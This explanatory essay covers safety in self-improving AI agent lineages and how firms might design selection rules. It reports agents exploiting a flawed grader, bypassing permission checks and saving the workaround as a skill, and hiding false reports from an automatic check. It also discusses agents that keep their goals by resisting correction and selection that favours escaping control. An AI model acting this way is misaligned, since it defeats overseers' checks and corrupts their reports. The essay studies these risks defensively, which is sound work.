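A trick can also spread between agents that aren't parent and child. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through their shared library within 27 minutes.

A workaround affects later generations only if something preserves it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that each get around a permission check to finish a job. One agent keeps no record of the workaround, so the failure ends with the job. The other saves it as a reusable skill, scores well with it and uses it again. If developers later train a model on that agent's work, the model may learn the workaround too, and deleting the saved skill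 won't remove it from the model.

Gong and colleagues call the study of such effects evolutionary safety. It covers how a system's safety properties survive, weaken or recover as the system builds on its own earlier changes. They describe six ways in which things can go wrong:

- The agent's priorities drift, for example towards finishing tasks and away from asking permission.
- Errors build on earlier errors.
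- False or malicious information gets into the agent's stored experience.
- A safeguard weakens while performance on tasks improves.
- The evaluator changes, or a fixed evaluator keeps favouring unsafe candidates.
- Unsafe tendencies pass to successors or to other systems.

One faulty update can do several of these at once. The damage is greatest when the update changes the procedure that approves later updates. A bad skill affects the jobs that use it, but an approval procedure that no longer runs security checks can let in any number of bad skills.

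To find out whether selection itself is favouring risky designs, Gong and colleagues compare the candidates that an agent proposed with those that the evaluator kept:

Δ = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here rₖ is the risk of candidate k, qₖ is its share of the proposals, and pₖ is its share after selection. Suppose there are two equally weighted proposals, one that takes a harmful action in 10% of cases and the other in 30%, so the average risk is 20%. If the evaluator always picks the second, the risk rises to 30%, a shift of ten percentage points. If the firm instead gives eight of its ten places to the second and two to the first, the average is 26%, a shift of six points.

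This is the selection term of the Price equation, with risk as the trait. It doesn't explain why an agent proposed a risky candidate. A firm can calculate it only if it keeps the rejected candidates and tests them the same way as the accepted ones, which it has little reason to do if it cares only about finding the winner.

It is hard to show that a trait passes down a lineage. If five successors share a fault, they may have inherited it, or they may all run on the same faulty model or have encountered the same bad data. A fault that testers first notice in the tenth version may have been there since the second. Gong and colleagues suggest introducing a known fault, letting the system update itself for a while, then removing the source and testing whether the fault remains. A matched copy with updates switched off shows what would have happened without them.

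The experiment with poisoned benchmark tasks comes fairly close to this design, since the hyperagent's descendants kept writing insecure code after further evolution on clean tasks. Most of the other evidence that Gong and colleagues cite concerns single steps. Some studies show that a hidden behaviour can survive later safety training, and others show that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the text doesn't visibly express it. These studies make it plausible that a gamed trait could last through many generations of self-designed systems, but they don't show how often it would or whether it would grow stronger.

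## How can the selection target be specified?

A firm that knows its test is imperfect still needs a rule for deciding which designs to keep. Any such rule settles four things, even if its writers didn't think about all of them. The coding firm's original rule looks like this:

| Choice | The firm's original rule |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Tasks passed out of 200 |
| Who or what judges | Automatic checks |
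| How scores become resources for descendants | Eight of the ten places to the higher scorer, two to the other |
| What no successor may change | The firm never said |

A flaw in the checks put the test-wise agent ahead, and the allocation rule then gave it eight places. A firm that couldn't fix the checks could still have limited the damage by splitting the places more evenly.

### Tasks that a machine can score

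Harris advises basing reproduction on a well-defined computational task rather than on people's opinions of the agents. If agents reproduce according to those opinions, selection favours deception as well as capability. If the task is to make code run faster, for example, a confident summary doesn't change the measured running time. Harris grants that agents may still game an automatic test, and claims only that such a test doesn't specifically favour deceiving people.

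Even that claim needs a qualification, because skill at fooling a program can also fool people. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent hid its false reports from an automatic check, and a person who relied on that check would have believed the false reports had stopped. Objective tasks also leave out part of what the firm wants, such as code that still works next year.

### Proof against a formal specification

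Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description. Some of its supporters proposed in 2026 that it could serve as a fitness function, because a proof can cover all inputs while a test tries only some. Finding a proof may be slow, but checking one is quick, and a rival who distrusts the designer can repeat the check.

CryptOpt, a working system, already does part of this. It searches for fast cryptographic code by making small random changes to a program, timing each version on real hardware and keeping the fastest. A separate checker then proves that the final version computes the same mathematical function as the original. The checker has itself been proved correct, so nobody has to trust the search. No checker can decide whether any two programs are equivalent in every case, but CryptOpt's makers designed theirs together with the search so that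 it should never reject a valid program. In principle, a language model could propose the changes instead of the random search.

Cryptography suits this method because people had already defined the function exactly. For most software, somebody has to write the specification. Suppose the firm asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and this is easy to prove. The firm can fix this case by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, but a customer's accounting system has thousands of such requirements, and many have never been written down. A valid proof of the wrong property may be worse than a test, because it gives people more confidence. If the firm asks a language model to write the specification, a machine is again setting the criterion.

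### People as judges

The impossibility theorems cover only fully automatic gates, so they don't rule out using human judgement. Moser and colleagues call this a design lesson rather than a loophole, but the theorems don't show that human judgement works.

Human review is slow. If the firm has 100 candidates per round and a careful review takes an engineer three hours, each round needs 300 hours of work. Reviewers who are short of time will rely on whatever they can judge quickly, such as a clear summary, and selection will then favour clear summaries. Harris's warning applies most strongly here, because each reviewer's verdict directly decides how many descendants a design gets.

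### The parent's present goals

A firm could instead let each agent approve its own successors. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved a version of this for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

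They imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug: typing a certain command replaces its goal of winning with one that gives full marks to everything. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.5 points per step while it is trying to win, and would earn only 0.1 if it stopped trying. Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, so earning one point at every step adds up to 10.

| Type of agent | How it judges the rewrite | Value of staying the same | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
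|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its future self will play as it does now | 5 | 5 | Is indifferent, so may rewrite by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account how its future self will play | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, while this result covers every optimal policy. The designer doesn't have to forbid self-modification. A ban written into the goal would be awkward anyway, because some rewrites, such as one that only makes the agent faster, are useful, and it may be hard to allow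 only those.

Keeping a goal is a benefit only if the goal is good. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers made a mistake. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, because that leaves the goal unchanged.

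The theorem also requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents whose decisions fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the chess example. With ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything. Discounting explains this. A total loss that starts 66 steps from now looks like a loss of less than 0.01 today, so an agent with this margin of error may accept a rewrite that causes it.

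Other imperfections are less dangerous. If the agent optimises perfectly but its goal is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the loss never exceeds 0.2. Losses from slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount rate don't grow over time either. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that their model has no operators who can correct the agent. Their result is a reason not to make the parent's approval the only check, since real agents make imperfect choices and small errors could build up over a long lineage.

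### Limits that no score can outweigh

Some failures are too serious to be offset by passing more tasks. Suppose the firm deducts ten points from any agent that disables a security check. An agent that gains 15 points by disabling one still gains five points overall. If the firm instead gives no places to any agent it catches disabling a check, no score can make up for the violation.

Rana and Singh propose limits of this kind for agents that could form lineages. The agents must not acquire cloud servers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. They must run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and pass shutdown tests that people have set in advance. A separate system logs any risky use of tools.

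A limit is only as effective as the firm's ability to detect breaches, and imperfect detection favours designs whose breaches go undetected. The firm can reduce this problem by making some breaches impossible, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does by keeping its search program out of the agents' reach. The firm then depends on the security of that separation, which agents selected for programming skill may become better at breaking.

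### Choosing among good candidates

The highest scorer is often the candidate whose score is most misleading. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed choosing at random from a group of good candidates instead of taking the top scorer. MIRI's announcement of the idea, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

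A q-quantilizer starts with a base distribution, a source of options that people already consider reasonably safe. It ranks the options by score and draws one from the top fraction q. It can therefore choose any option at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee that follows. If hidden harms cost k on average in the base distribution, and the score never underrates an option, then

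average true score ≥ average measured score − k/q

Suppose a trusted proposer writes 1,000 candidates whose scores follow a bell curve, with an average of 120 tasks and a standard deviation of six. One of the 1,000 does hidden damage worth 200 tasks, so k = 0.2. In the worst case, that candidate has the highest score.

| Rule | Average measured score | Chance of choosing the harmful candidate | Average true score |
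|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any candidate at random (q = 1) | 120 | 0.1% | 119.8 |
| Choose from the top 10% | 130.5 | 1% | 128.5 |
| Choose from the top 1% | 136 | 10% | 116 |
| Take the highest scorer | 139 | 100% | −61 |

The top 10% rule is the best of these four, but the firm could work that out only if it knew how common and how severe the hidden harm was.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control problems and games. In one, the score was how far a simulated hopping robot leaned forward, while the true goal was to hop forward without falling. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the true goal than the maximisers in all three problems. But only one quantilizer, which learned from the top 1% of demonstrations in the hopping task, clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations.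 On the other two problems, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against choosing the highest scorer than for quantilizing instead of copying people.

The guarantee weakens if the firm repeats the choice. With q = 0.1, one round can make a harmful option ten times as likely, and ten rounds can make a harmful sequence of choices up to ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to series of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but only for problems with a limited number of possible states, and the set of all programs an agent might write doesn't fit that description well. In successor design, the base distribution also changes. After the first round, the candidates come from agents shaped by earlier selection, so being close to that distribution no longer means being close to something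 people trusted. If only harmful designs can reach a high score, choosing at random among the high scorers doesn't help.

### Human checks that don't set reproduction

Harris would keep human judgement out of reproduction, while Moser and colleagues recommend occasional human grounding. These positions don't strictly conflict, because Harris warns against judgements that contribute directly to a design's fitness. But if human checks had no effect, the gate would be as automatic as it is without them. The practical question is how the checks can have an effect without rewarding each design for impressing the people doing the checking.

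People could use audits to check the test rather than to select designs, so that a candidate's own audit never affects its place. Suppose automatic scores decide all ten places in each round. Engineers then examine thirty pieces of work from each of ten accepted and ten rejected candidates, without knowing which candidates were accepted. At first, 70% of the accepted candidates' work passes, compared with 55% of the rejected candidates' work. Ten rounds later, the figures are 61% and 60%. The test no longer picks out better designs, so the firm stops the search and rewrites the test.

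A candidate that fools the auditors may help keep a test it does well on, but every other candidate that does well on that test benefits equally. Selection for fooling people should therefore be much weaker than when the auditors' verdict on each design decides how many places that design gets. This selection can become stronger once one lineage fills the population, because that lineage then gets the whole benefit. A parent agent that knows about the audits could also design successors to pass them, even if selection doesn't favor doing so.

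Letting auditors veto individual designs catches more flaws than auditing the test but, like any imperfect penalty, it favours designs whose flaws nobody can see. Vetoes are probably still worth having for severe harms, where letting an obvious fault through would be worse. For ordinary quality, auditing the test seems the better compromise, though a bad test can do damage until the next audit.

### From scores to descendants

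Harris recommends bounded fitness, because his convergence theorem fails without it. A firm can bound fitness even if the score has no limit. Suppose the score is how many times faster an agent makes a piece of training code. If s is the speed-up, the firm could set

fitness = 4s / (s + 10)

A twofold speed-up then has a fitness of 0.67, a tenfold one 2, and a 52-fold one 3.35. Fitness cannot exceed 4. The 52-fold design gets five times as many descendants as the twofold one under this formula, whereas it would get 26 times as many if fitness were equal to the speed-up, s.

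The bound also limits the effect of a fault in the test. An agent that breaks the timer and records a millionfold speed-up still has a fitness just below 4. But real improvements add less and less fitness as speed-ups grow, so a design ten times faster than the 52-fold one gets only 17% more descendants.

Harris's theorem also requires running locked copies of earlier designs, which eventually crowd out the agents that redesign themselves. The firm can avoid that by storing earlier designs as files, which take up no computing places and let the firm undo a series of bad updates. But stored designs don't multiply on their own, so the theorem no longer guarantees that fitness will converge.

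### Controlling reproduction

Every allocation rule assumes that agents can't get computing power in some other way. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to "gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection pressures", according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. Under this proposal, as described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, people would have to approve any deployment and any attempt by an AI system to host itself. Developers would record where adapters and merged models came from and review them before use. Routine tests would put deceptive systems at a disadvantage.

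The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that human control over reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". This follows from the biologists' argument that imperfect control selects for systems that escape it. Such control is a realistic aim for one firm that owns all the machines in its loop, but it is much harder to achieve for models that anybody can download and modify.

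Müller and colleagues defend strict measures by appealing to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay when a threat is serious or irreversible. But the principle refers to "cost-effective measures", and central control has drawbacks. Whoever ran it would set the criterion for which designs everyone else could reproduce, and a mistake in that criterion would affect every lineage at once. The case for tight control is strongest for agents that can copy themselves and much weaker for a chatbot whose prompt somebody rewords.

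It is also unclear what counts as reproduction. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. The agent can change a great deal without making a copy that a person could reject. Rana and Singh therefore want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and reward models as well as model weights. Such records help people trace a fault once someone has noticed it.

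### A specification for a coding agent

Suppose the firm starts again with ten agents. In each round, every agent proposes ten successors, and some of these 100 candidates fill the ten places in the next round. The firm could write the following specification.

| Choice | Rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Each candidate attempts 150 fixed tasks and 50 that people have written for that round, with a limit of one hour per task. | Passing says little about whether the code will still work in a year. |
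| | Every fifth round, current and saved designs repeat some tasks with a limit of ten hours. | Agents may recognise the re-test, and some losses take longer than ten hours to appear. |
| Who or what judges | Automatic checks score the tasks. Where a task has an exact definition, the candidate must also supply a proof. | Agents can game the checks, and the definition may leave something out. |
| | Every fifth round, people audit the work of ten accepted and ten rejected candidates. The results can change the test but not a candidate's places. | A bad test can do harm between audits, and a lineage that fills the population gains by fooling the auditors. |
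| How scores become resources | The firm draws ten candidates at random from the top 20. | A harmful candidate can be five times as likely to get a place as in a blind draw, and this factor can compound over rounds. |
| | No parent may fill more than three places. Saved designs take any places left over. | Real improvements spread more slowly, and different parents may share a fault. |
| What no successor may change | The tests, scores, logs, saved designs and allocation program are on machines that agents can't write to. | An agent may find a security flaw, and selection will favour it if that raises its score. |
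| | A person must approve every new copy, server and merged component, and can withdraw the approval. | Notes and memories can carry changes without a new copy, and approval may become routine. |
| | A candidate that disables a security check or reports a test it never ran gets no places. | Breaches that nobody detects still pay. |
| | Only named people may change these rules, and they must re-score the saved designs whenever they do. | A rival with looser rules may move faster, and the firm may loosen its own to keep up. |

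This specification could still have let the test-wise agent through. New tasks might have exposed it, as the engineer's replacement checks did. If they hadn't, its successors could have taken at most three of the ten places in the next round, and people would have had until the next audit to discover that its code failed for more customers.
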